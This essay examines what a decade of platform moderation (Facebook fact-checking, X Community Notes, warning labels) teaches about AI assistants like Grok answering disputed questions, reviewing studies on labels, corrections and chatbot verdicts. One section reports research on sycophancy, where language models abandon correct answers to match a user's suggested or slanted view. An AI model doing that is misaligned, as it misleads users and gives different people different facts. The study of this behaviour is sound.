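# What platform content moderation history teaches about AI assistants that answer disputed factual and political questions

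## How platforms came to judge facts, and how a chatbot's answer differs

Content moderation means deciding what happens to posts on a social media platform. Staff or software can remove a post, demote it so that fewer people see it, label it, add context beneath it, or leave it alone. Much of this work concerns nudity, harassment, fraud and terrorism. Another, bitterly disputed part is deciding whether a post about a vaccine, an election or a war is true, and what to do if it is not.

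Since 2016 the large platforms have tried paying professional fact-checkers, attaching warning labels, publishing notes written by users, and sending hard cases to an outside board. People now bring the same disputed factual and political questions to AI assistants (chatbots built on language models), which answer in their own words. The platforms' ten years of trial and error are the closest precedent for the assistants' developers. How well it applies depends partly on how similar moderating posts is to answering questions, and the two are less similar than they first look.

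### What a platform can do to a post

The definition of moderation in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, covers any measure against illegal or rule-breaking posts that affects their "availability, visibility, and accessibility" (quoted in Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, 2025). It therefore includes pushing a post down the feed or cutting off its advertising income, as well as deleting it.

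Platforms mostly use the milder measures against falsehoods. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, removes misinformation only when it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion by the Oversight Board, Meta's outside review body. The company leaves other misinformation up and has to choose among labels, notes and demotion.

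Those choices apply at separate layers of the product. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team, lists four: the inventory (the posts themselves), the ranking, the recommendations and the advertising. Each has its own standard. A company intervenes more readily when its software pushes content to people than when they chose to follow it, and more readily when the potential audience is large. So a false post can remain on its author's page while the platform ranks it lower, stops recommending it and refuses to run it as an advertisement.

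### From fact-checkers to Grok

Facebook began its fact-checking partnerships in December 2016, after weeks of criticism over fake news in that year's US presidential election. The first partners were Snopes, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, ABC and the Associated Press, as Nieman Lab reported in *Clamping down on viral fake news, Facebook partners with sites like Snopes* (2016). Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, wrote in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (2016) that "we cannot become arbiters of truth ourselves". Facebook would send suspect stories to the partners. If they identified a story as fake, Facebook would flag it as "disputed", link to the fact-check, warn anyone about to share the story and bar it from advertising, and might rank it lower. The programme was aimed narrowly at "the clear hoaxes spread by spammers for their own gain".

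*Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025) is PolitiFact's own account of how this worked in practice. Meta's systems identified posts that looked doubtful. The fact-checkers chose among them, did original reporting and rated each claim. Meta then reduced the post's distribution, attached the warning label, notified people who had shared the post, and used software to apply the same fact-check to similar claims. Meta also decided what could be fact-checked, and it exempted politicians. The fact-checkers never had the power to take anything down. A scale later replaced the single "disputed" flag. Meta's report on disinfocode.eu, a site for companies' reports under the EU's disinformation code, lists the ratings as False, Partly False, Altered and Missing Context.

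The Oversight Board, a second outside body, began work in 2020. Meta funds it to review the company's moderation decisions. The board issued more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, board members Carozza and Nossel (2025) write that the company "wanted out of the hotseat" after scandals over incitement in Myanmar and foreign interference in elections.

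Twitter, now X, asked its users to judge facts. In January 2021 it opened a US pilot named Birdwatch, in which volunteers wrote notes on misleading tweets. Twitter's *Introducing Birdwatch, a community-based approach to misinformation* reports more than 100 interviews with people across the political spectrum, who liked the idea of notes coming from the community rather than from Twitter or a central authority. At first the notes appeared only on a separate site. According to *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), a small random group of US users began to see notes on tweets in March 2022, and users worldwide in December 2022, two months after Elon Musk bought the company. Between those dates, Twitter renamed Birdwatch Community Notes. A note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. YouTube announced a similar pilot in June 2024 and TikTok in April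 2025.

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with notes modelled on X's. He said the fact-checkers were politically biased. Meta began testing the notes that March. Three weeks later it made them public and closed the US fact-checking programme, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*.

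Meta's third-party fact-checking program continues outside the United States, with less funding. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* (January 2026) reported that Meta had renewed many of its foreign contracts to the end of 2026, often at significantly lower pay. In September, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It hid the test notes from the public and left fact-checking there unchanged for the time being, but said that a full launch would mean "transitioning our third-party fact checking program", according to a translation quoted in Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). The Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

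Meanwhile, X's users had started asking a chatbot to check claims. On 7 March 2025, X began letting anyone bring Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI, into a thread by tagging it. Fact-checking was not Grok's main purpose, but people immediately used it for that. "@grok is this true" was the most common message to the chatbot in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, as cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026).

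The partners, board members and volunteers were all outside the company, so each scheme let the platform act on or publish judgements it could attribute to somebody else. Grok's verdicts, by contrast, come from a model that xAI built.

### Settled, open and value questions

How hard a dispute is to judge depends on the kind of question. A settled question is one that the evidence answers, even though part of the public disputes the answer. One example is whether childhood vaccines cause autism, which they do not. An open question is one that the evidence does not yet answer, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, which researchers have studied for decades. A value question is one that evidence alone cannot answer. Two people could agree on every figure about crime and punishment and still disagree about whether a state may ever execute a murderer.

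Real questions usually mix facts and values. Someone who asks whether their state should bring back the death penalty is asking about values, but also about deterrence, and quite possibly about money. Many people assume that executing a prisoner is cheaper than imprisoning one for life, but in the United States it generally costs more. An assistant that treats the whole question as opinion won't correct that mistake, while one that treats it as purely factual will slip in a moral judgement that no study supports.

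Platforms could mostly avoid this difficulty by choosing which claims to check. Mosseri's "clear hoaxes" were settled questions almost by definition, and Sanders and Catalanello describe a programme focused on claims that the evidence shows to be clearly misleading or false. An assistant's users choose which questions it gets. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used a language model to sort 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 by what the user wanted. Requests to verify something made up 17.8%. Another 12.5% fell under "debate", a category that includes prompts such as "Who is right?" and "What do you think about this?", as well as non-political questions such as whether Messi is better than Ronaldo. Politics came up in 38% of all exchanges. The model matched human coders only fairly well, so the shares are approximate, but requests for Grok's opinion were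 clearly not rare.

### A decision about a post and an answer to a question

The table compares a platform's decision with an assistant's answer, and adds Grok's replies on X, which have features of each.

| | Platform acting on a post | Assistant answering in private | Grok replying on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | A user, with a fact-checker's or volunteers' judgement attached | The company's model | The company's model, inside other people's conversation |
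| What the decision covers | Whether to remove, demote, label or add context | Everything the answer says, including emphasis and tone | The same, usually about one post |
| Whether silence is possible | Yes, and it is the usual outcome | Barely, since a refusal is also a reply | Barely |
| Who sees the result | Anyone who comes across the post | The person who asked | Anyone who opens the thread, in practice few |
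| What record remains | The post and its label; on X, public data about the notes too | A chat that the user and the company hold | A public reply under the question |

The most important difference is who is speaking. Carozza and Nossel write that moderation deals mainly with what users may post, while disputes over language models concern what the company's product tells the user. An assistant can cite a fact-checker or report that experts disagree, but it still picks the expert and writes the sentence. A user who thinks the answer is slanted can blame only the assistant's maker.

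A language model, as Forum AI describes it, combines layers that were separate on platforms. The model is both the inventory and the ranking, and it also suggests what to ask next. "There is no post to take down," Forum AI writes. The company has to decide what the answer should say, whereas a platform only had to decide whether someone else's words could stay up. Forum AI sells evaluations of AI models, scored against standards that outside experts help write, so it has a commercial interest in the essay's closing call for more independent evaluation. Its description of how models differ from platforms does not depend on that conclusion and seems right, with one qualification.

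Chatbots still involve some yes-or-no decisions about what users can see. In 2024 Stanusch and colleagues tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with questions about the European Parliament and US presidential elections. Copilot and Gemini gave stock refusals to some prompts, and the code of Copilot's web page suggested that a separate layer was blocking the model's output. The researchers call this "active" moderation, as opposed to "passive" moderation, which works by further training the model. Blocking an answer this way closely resembles taking down a post. Forum AI accepts such filters but wants them to do as little as possible, because a crude filter restarts the argument over takedowns in a new setting.

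People can also see when an assistant refuses to answer, but when a platform does nothing about a post, readers cannot tell whether someone checked it and found it sound, whether a note is waiting for votes, or whether nobody looked. Wack and Warren looked up what Community Notes had done with 29,294 posts on X that at least one user had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Nobody had written a note for 84.4% of the posts, and only 3.3% had a note on display. Of the posts for which the researchers could recover an answer from Grok, it judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to give one on 2.1%. Some of Grok's replies were missing from the data, so the true share without a verdict may be higher, but the gap is still large. A notes system can show nothing until a note is ready, while an assistant has to respond within seconds, even to open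 questions and questions of value, without knowing much about who is asking.

A chatbot's answer reaches one person instead of everyone who sees a post, and it leaves less evidence behind. Platform safety teams often caught false stories by the speed and pattern of resharing, paying little attention to the content, but private chats have no resharing to track. Outside researchers lose even more evidence. The public Community Notes data that Wack and Warren used held 3,133,544 notes and more than 235 million ratings, enough to reconstruct what contributors wrote about a given post and how others rated their notes. No comparable data exists for private chats. Because the same prompt can produce different answers and companies do not open their moderation decisions to outsiders, Stanusch and colleagues recommend asking the chatbots each question many times and recording the answers.

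Grok writes its replies on X on demand and in its own words, as a chatbot does in a private chat. But the replies concern a particular post, and strangers can read them. They also leave a public record, which is why so much of the research on how people use assistants to check facts is about Grok. The results may not fully apply to private assistants, because people who tag Grok are often arguing in front of others, and some are mocking the poster more than asking a question.

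These replies are public, but they reach fewer people than a label does. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok answered within a median of 2.68 minutes of being asked, whereas the first note to earn a "helpful" rating took a median of 21 hours from the time of the post. However, the median reply got only 44 impressions and no likes. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (DFRLab, 2025) describes an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that drew more than 6.8 million views on X in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. The man who uploaded it insisted it was real, dared other users to check with Grok, and tagged the chatbot himself. Grok contradicted him, but viewers had to open the thread to find its reply, whereas a warning label would have been shown to everyone who watched the video from then on.

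## Which claims get checked

On Facebook, software picked out most of the doubtful posts that fact-checkers chose from. According to Facebook's *Responding to The Guardian* (2018), the software used machine learning and relied on signals such as users' reports and comments like "No way this is real!". Meta also looked at how fast a post was spreading and searched for keywords, according to iMEdD Lab. Fact-checkers did not have to take anything from the resulting list and could rate stories that were not on it.

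Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* asks fact-checkers to put "provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential" first, and excludes opinion, obvious satire and posts with no verifiable claim. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* adds that minor inaccuracies are not a priority. A fact-checker who follows this guidance will publish few verdicts of "true", because it favours claims that already look false.

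Fact-checkers' own habits narrowed the choice further. Cazzamatta's *The truth game* (2025) drew on 40 interviews and 3,154 debunking articles from eight countries. According to Wack and Warren's summary, she found that fact-checkers take up a claim only if it can be checked, the evidence and staff are available, and it has gone viral. Her separate study of news agencies' fact-checking units, *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* (2025), found that 90% to 100% of articles dealt with online rumours at every agency except Germany's dpa. Claims by domestic politicians got much less attention.

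### How much the fact-checkers missed

*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) starts from a list of rumours, so it can show which ones fact-checkers left out, unlike studies that start from a fact-checker's archive. During the 2022 US midterm elections, a group of research organizations had logged 135 false, misleading or unsupported election stories on Twitter, which together accounted for more than 1.8 million posts. Wack and colleagues searched Google for fact-checks of each story and found 164, covering only 63 of the stories (47%). Several organizations had often checked the same story, while the other 72 stories had no fact-checks.

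Popularity made little difference to whether fact-checkers covered a story. They covered 54% of the stories that spread unusually fast on their first day and 45% of the rest. The type of claim mattered more. They covered all 9 stories about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about people being kept from voting. Vote totals are public, but a voter's account of being turned away from a polling station is hard to confirm or refute remotely. Fact-checkers also covered 52% of right-leaning stories and 21% of left-leaning ones, but after controlling for the type of claim and other features, Wack and colleagues found little evidence that partisanship explained the gap.

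The fact-checks were also late. The median story had been circulating for four days when its first fact-check came out, three days after its busiest period had ended. By then, 79% of the posts about it were already up. Links to fact-checks made up 1.2% of the conversation about the stories that were checked.

The search probably missed some fact-checks, since it counted only those that appeared in Google's first ten results and came from outlets rated highly for credibility and neutrality. But coverage should be close to its highest for a national election in the country with the most fact-checking organizations.

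### The shortage of "true" verdicts

Choosing claims because they look false leaves another gap. People can also be wrong by doubting something true, and fact-checkers rarely address that mistake. Wack and Warren analysed a dataset of about 118,000 claims checked by 39 English-language organizations between 1995 and 2025. Only 8% of the verdicts were "true", and the share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, was the exception, with 74%.

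Wack and Warren studied how often the claims people doubt are accurate. They collected 47,899 requests, a tenth of the replies on X in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". Excluding deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies left 29,294 top-level posts. They used a Claude model to classify Grok's answers. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of those true.

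The study's main weakness is that it relies on Grok's own verdicts. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model independently judge a sample of the same posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. After adjusting for the disagreements and counting each request separately, the true share was 50.2%. However, two language models can make the same mistakes. In an earlier test by Renault and colleagues, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker only 58% of the time, about as often as the professionals agreed with each other. The data also cover only one platform for two months, and about a quarter of the requests looked rhetorical (leaving those out raises the true share to 53.2%). Still, Grok's errors would have to be overwhelmingly in one direction to bring the 51% close to the fact-checkers' 8%.

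Community Notes has the same gap because of a rule. Anyone who writes a note must classify the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and X displays only notes of the first kind. Contributors still wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, 27% of all the notes on those posts. Raters marked them helpful more often than critical notes (61% of ratings against 50%), but X showed none of them to the public. The company had paused ratings decisions on confirming notes in March 2022 because raters often said the tweet did not need a note. It later resumed them but still does not show the notes under posts, though its documentation says it plans to.

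Critical notes were also scarce, appearing on only 3.3% of the queried posts. Contributors concentrated on popular posts, writing notes on 34% of the most-liked fifth of the sample and 1% of the least-liked fifth. But even in the most-liked fifth, only 6% of posts displayed a note. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply to a request. When a note appeared, it did so a median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

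A verdict of "true" can also miss what is wrong with a post. Wack and Warren looked at the 171 notes that X displayed on posts Grok had judged true. More than half contradicted Grok outright, but 37% objected to something other than the central claim, such as misleading framing, missing context or an outdated fact. In those cases, Grok and the note could both be right.

### What people infer from a missing label

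Labeling only some false posts can also lead readers to assume that posts without a label have passed a fact-check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this inference and tested it in two experiments.

It is partly reasonable for readers to infer that an unlabelled post is more likely to be true. Suppose a feed contains 100 true posts and 100 false ones, and fact-checkers correctly label 30 of the false ones. Of the 170 unlabelled posts, 100 are true, so an unlabelled post now has a 59% chance of being true, up from 50%. But the 70 unlabelled false posts gain as much credibility from this inference as the true ones.

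In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. One group saw Facebook's original warning, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on half of the false headlines. The warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Average ratings rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These effects were small, possibly because many participants overlooked the warning.

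The second experiment used a prominent red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. It added a group that saw "TRUE" stamps on some of the true headlines. The table shows the percentage of headlines people said they would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
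| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When people saw only "FALSE" stamps, they became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect and slightly reversed it. People's explanations fit this pattern. Of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38% thought the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16% of those who saw both kinds.

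Pennycook and colleagues warn that labelling could increase belief in falsehoods overall if fact-checkers label fewer than a third of false headlines. A label reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points and a missing label raised it by 6.4, so the two effects on sharing balance when about 32% of false headlines have labels. The accuracy ratings from the first experiment give a threshold nearer a fifth.

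Both calculations make the doubtful assumption that a missing label means as much to readers when labels are rare as when they are common. Participants in the second experiment were told that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, but on a real platform the share is tiny. If fact-checkers had labelled only 3 of the 100 false posts in the example, an unlabelled post would have a 51% chance of being true, and a well-informed reader would hardly change their mind. Even with 30 labels, such a reader's belief would drop to zero for the labelled posts and rise to 59% for the other 70 false posts, lowering their average belief in false posts from 50% to 41%. Labelling does net harm only if readers greatly overestimate how much gets checked. Pennycook and colleagues note that the implied truth effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines are never checked.

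The "TRUE" stamps worked because they made it clear that an unstamped headline had not been checked. Professional fact-checkers seldom publish confirmations that a claim is true, and X does not display them.

### When the user chooses the claim

An assistant answers the questions people bring to it, so most of this selection problem disappears. No staff shortage forces it to check a vote count instead of a voter's story, and it can say that a claim is true. Its answers also do not appear beside a feed of unlabelled posts. But a weaker form of the implied truth effect could remain within an answer. Someone who pastes in an article and gets two errors corrected may assume the assistant checked everything else.

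Which claims get checked now depends on what people think to ask. In the sample Bobek and colleagues studied, 80% of requests to Grok were replies in an existing thread. Requests for information, such as who is in a picture, were the largest category at 37%, about twice the share of requests to verify a claim. Three-quarters of the users asked only once. Grok answers within minutes, but requests to verify a post came a median of six hours after it went up, so many readers will have seen the post before anyone asks.

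People who believe a false claim have little reason to ask about it. A label or note can still reach them, but an answer from Grok generally doesn't, because few people besides the asker see it. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often people asked Grok about a post and its chances of getting a helpful note from volunteers, after accounting for the post's popularity and subject. They suggest that X could use these requests to help decide what to check, much as Facebook used comments expressing disbelief.

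### How the wording changes the answer

A fact-checker rewrites a claim before rating it, but an assistant receives it in the user's words, often with a hint about the answer the user expects. Language models tend to follow such hints even when the hints are wrong, a behavior researchers call sycophancy.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) measured how a user's suggested answer affects a model's accuracy on questions with a single correct answer. The study put 42,608 trivia and science questions to 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model got every question without a suggestion, then with correct and incorrect suggestions phrased in 21 ways. Without a suggestion, the models averaged 57% correct. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong, accuracy fell to 28%.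 It fell to about 41% when the user attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert. Users who said they were "not very sure" had the least influence. Claiming expertise or warning the model that the user would evaluate its response had almost the same effect as a plain "I think".

Every model was affected. The larger ones kept their correct answers more often, but were no better at correcting their own errors when the user suggested another wrong answer. The 28% figure needs some caution, because a model may treat "what do we think?" as an invitation to play along. Some of the lost points are debatable. One of the questions on which models most often changed their answer was what sort of creature a water moccasin is. For such questions, the "wrong" suggestion was sometimes just a broader or narrower category. The models also had to reply in a word or phrase, without reasoning, and the study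 included none of the leading commercial models.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, including commercial ones such as recent versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The questions were about personal choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat, so the results measure agreement rather than factual error. In five of six model families, the newest models agreed less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", while the oldest had agreed about as often or more. But changing "right?" to "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 percentage points on average. Writing "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points over the neutral question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models' apparent progress against sycophancy therefore didn't extend to these other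 wordings, which revealed the same preference.

The hint can also be in how the facts are described. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics. It kept the facts the same but slanted the question, added a slanted premise before it, or did both. Models that scored well on each version separately still changed their answers between versions. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that models changed even their accounts of objective facts to match the prompt's slant, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that loaded terms and premises in political questions had a similar effect.

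Unlike a fact-checker's bias, this one can give different people different answers. Everyone who came across a labelled post saw the same label, whether or not fact-checkers had been right to pick that post. But two people who disagree about a vaccine can each ask an assistant in their own terms and get an answer that leans their way, without seeing the other's. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found much more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more still when they wrote in the first person. "@grok is this true" is therefore one of the safer ways to ask, although the post it replies to may contain a slanted premise.

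## What labels and corrections do to belief

Checking the right claim achieves little unless the verdict changes what people think. Researchers have tested whether labels, fact-checks and chatbots do this, but they have measured four different outcomes, and a correction can improve one while making another worse.

Belief is how accurate a person thinks a claim is. Sharing is whether they would pass it on, which can depend on their reputation as much as on what they believe. Discernment is the gap between their belief in true claims and in false ones. General scepticism is a tendency to doubt claims whether or not they are true. Suppose someone believes 60% of the true headlines they see and 30% of the false ones. A warning that lowers both figures by 15 points reduces their belief in falsehoods, but it does so by making them more sceptical and doesn't improve their discernment, because the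 gap is still 30 points.

A meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, cited by Wack and Warren, found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news, so it isn't clear that they need more scepticism.

### The backfire effect

Facebook withdrew its "disputed" flags in December 2017, a year after introducing them, and began showing related articles beside suspect stories instead. It did so partly because a red flag might strengthen the beliefs of people who already accepted the story.

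The backfire effect occurs when a correction makes a person believe a false claim more strongly. The best-known evidence came from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles containing a misleading claim, with or without a correction. In one experiment, conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons before the 2003 invasion were more likely to believe that Iraq had them than conservatives who read no correction.

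Later researchers mostly failed to find the backfire effect. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose polarized issues on which corrections seemed likely to backfire, but people generally moved towards the facts. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites that work and three large survey experiments by Guess and Coppock as evidence that backfire is uncommon. Corrections may still backfire occasionally. *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021) describes a Twitter study in which corrections had the intended effect on Democrats and the opposite effect on Republicans.

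The same paper describes an experiment in which a general warning about false news lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines, a "disputed" tag lowered it further, and a "rated false" tag lowered it most. Facebook's first flag, "disputed", may therefore have been weak because it was vague. It meant that people disagreed about a story, which many readers already knew.

A person can accept a correction and still resent whoever issued it. An experiment that measures only belief in the claim will not detect this backlash.

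### What warning labels achieved

In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), Cameron Martel and David Rand reviewed research on labels that appear with a post, as opposed to corrections people read later. They concluded that labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread, generally across party lines, though the size of the benefit depends on the label's design and on the content.

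Martel and Rand then studied people who distrust fact-checkers, the group on whom labels seemed least likely to work. Their 21 experiments had 14,133 American participants, who saw true and false headlines and either rated their accuracy or said whether they would share them. One group saw warnings on most of the false headlines, and the other saw none. Warnings reduced belief in the labelled headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. All these reductions are relative to the levels in the unwarned group, not percentage points.

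Distrust therefore reduced the labels' effect but did not eliminate it. Martel and Rand offer several possible reasons why the labels still worked on distrustful people. Some people may tell a survey that they distrust fact-checkers mainly to show which political side they are on. Others may trust fact-checkers' competence but not their choice of which claims to check. A warning may also prompt people to look harder at the headline, or to worry about how sharing it would affect their reputation. That worry would fit the finding that labels reduced sharing more than belief among the distrustful, whereas in the whole sample they reduced belief slightly more than sharing.

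In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief more than willingness to share. Belief in the claim an image implied fell by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, while willingness to share fell by 0.15 and 0.11.

An 18-month study led by researchers at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, examined real Facebook posts rather than survey answers about sharing. One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at AFP Factuel, the French news agency's fact-checking unit, from December 2021, and recorded the origin, topic and spread of 944 hoax stories that the unit considered. The team compared the stories AFP checked with similar ones it did not check, for reasons such as lack of time or definitive evidence. Indicator reported that fact-checking reduced the reach of false and misleading stories, and that part of the reduction may have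 come from users' own behaviour rather than Meta's demotion of the posts.

This is better evidence about what happens on a platform than any survey, but AFP did not choose at random which stories to check, and a story that nobody can definitively disprove may spread differently from one that is easy to refute. The study also measured reach, so it cannot show whether the people who still saw a labelled post stopped believing it. Indicator's reporter discloses in the article having helped set up Facebook's programme in 2016.

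### When true claims lose credibility

Most of these results concern false claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) also measured belief in true ones in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on spotting misinformation or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false statements and three true ones on a four-point scale.

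Nearly all the interventions lowered belief in false statements in the United States and, less consistently, in Poland. Many also lowered belief in true statements. In the United States, a fact-check that emphasized who had made a false claim reduced the perceived accuracy of false statements by 0.35 points and of true statements by 0.11. A version that emphasized the claim itself reduced belief in false statements by 0.37 points, with no significant loss for true statements. The pattern reversed in Poland, where only the version emphasizing the claim reduced belief in true statements, so the results don't clearly favor either version for fact-checkers. None of the effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant.

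Whether a correction like the first American one does more good than harm depends on how much of what people read is false. If every point of belief counts equally and the effect extends to everything a person reads, the loss of belief in true claims outweighs the drop in belief in false ones whenever less than about 23% of the claims are false. Hoes and colleagues make the same argument without the arithmetic. They say that most people see much less misinformation than reliable news, so a small rise in general scepticism could be harmful.

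That conclusion calls for some caution. Fact-checking improved Americans' discernment, while the media-literacy tips and news coverage did not. When the American participants answered a second survey a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. Hoes and colleagues also found little effect on trust in institutions. In 2024 the journal published an *Author Correction* that added the study's funding from Facebook/Meta to its declaration of competing interests. The article had mentioned the funding only in its acknowledgements.

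A mistaken warning label can do more direct damage by lowering belief in something true. This is the tainted truth effect, the counterpart of the implied truth effect. Two earlier studies cited by He and colleagues found it (Freeze and colleagues, 2021; Horne and Nevo, 2025).

Even sensible readers can be misled by mistaken labels. Suppose fact-checkers label 100 posts as false and make five mistakes. Readers cannot tell which five, so a person who follows the labels will stop believing five true posts along with the 95 false ones. A better record gives people more reason to trust all of a fact-checker's labels, including the wrong ones. Even an accurate label can reduce belief in true claims if readers misread it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubted headlines with that label, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that AI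 had done all the work.

### Verdicts from a chatbot

He and colleagues tested whether these findings hold when the fact-checker is a language model, and whether its political slant matters. They built two chatbots with web search on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They limited one chatbot's searches to left-leaning news outlets and instructed it to convey left-leaning principles. The other had right-leaning sources and instructions. Each answer began with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", gave an explanation in under 300 words and cited sources, including fact-checking sites where possible.

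The 705 American participants each rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated their trust again. In the first study, 412 people used one chatbot for four headlines and the other for the remaining four. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it throughout. They were not told that the chatbots had political instructions, but they saw examples of the outlets each would search, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones or Fox News and Breitbart. The table shows the average change in trust, in points.

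| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1, both chatbots | Study 2, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct chatbot verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, among both liberals and conservatives. Platform labels rarely attempted to raise trust in true headlines. But when a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in it fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. People were harder to convince that a false headline was true, though wrong verdicts still raised trust in false headlines.

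The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first study, a correct "True" verdict raised trust less when both the headline and the chatbot were politically distant from the participant, but He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. So right-leaning participants generally accepted corrections even from a chatbot they recognised as left-leaning.

When participants could choose, however, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. So people will listen to a fact-checker from the other side, but many won't choose it. Their choice matters because the left-leaning chatbot correctly identified 88% to 91% of true headlines, compared with 80% to 86% for the right-leaning one. Accuracy on false headlines was closer, at 90% to 91% for the left-leaning chatbot and 85% to 91% for the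 right-leaning one.

The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. No control group rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot in between, so participants may have changed some of their ratings to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The chatbots' errors were also not random. The headlines they got wrong may have been unusually ambiguous, and people might react differently to a mistake about a plain fact.

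The accuracy figures probably also overstate the chatbots' ability. He and colleagues took all their false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbots to consult such sites, so for many of the headlines a professional had already published the answer. An assistant would have less information to draw on for the many rumours that fact-checkers never check.

An older experiment gave a much worse result. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, others saw fact-checks by humans, and a control group saw none. Separate groups said either whether they believed the headlines or whether they would share them, because asking people whether a headline is accurate can change what they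 are willing to share.

ChatGPT's verdicts did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Among people who had to read the verdicts, the gap between belief in true and false headlines shrank by 4.5 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Human fact-checks widened that gap by 18 points, almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines. They also widened the gap between sharing of true and false headlines by 9 points.

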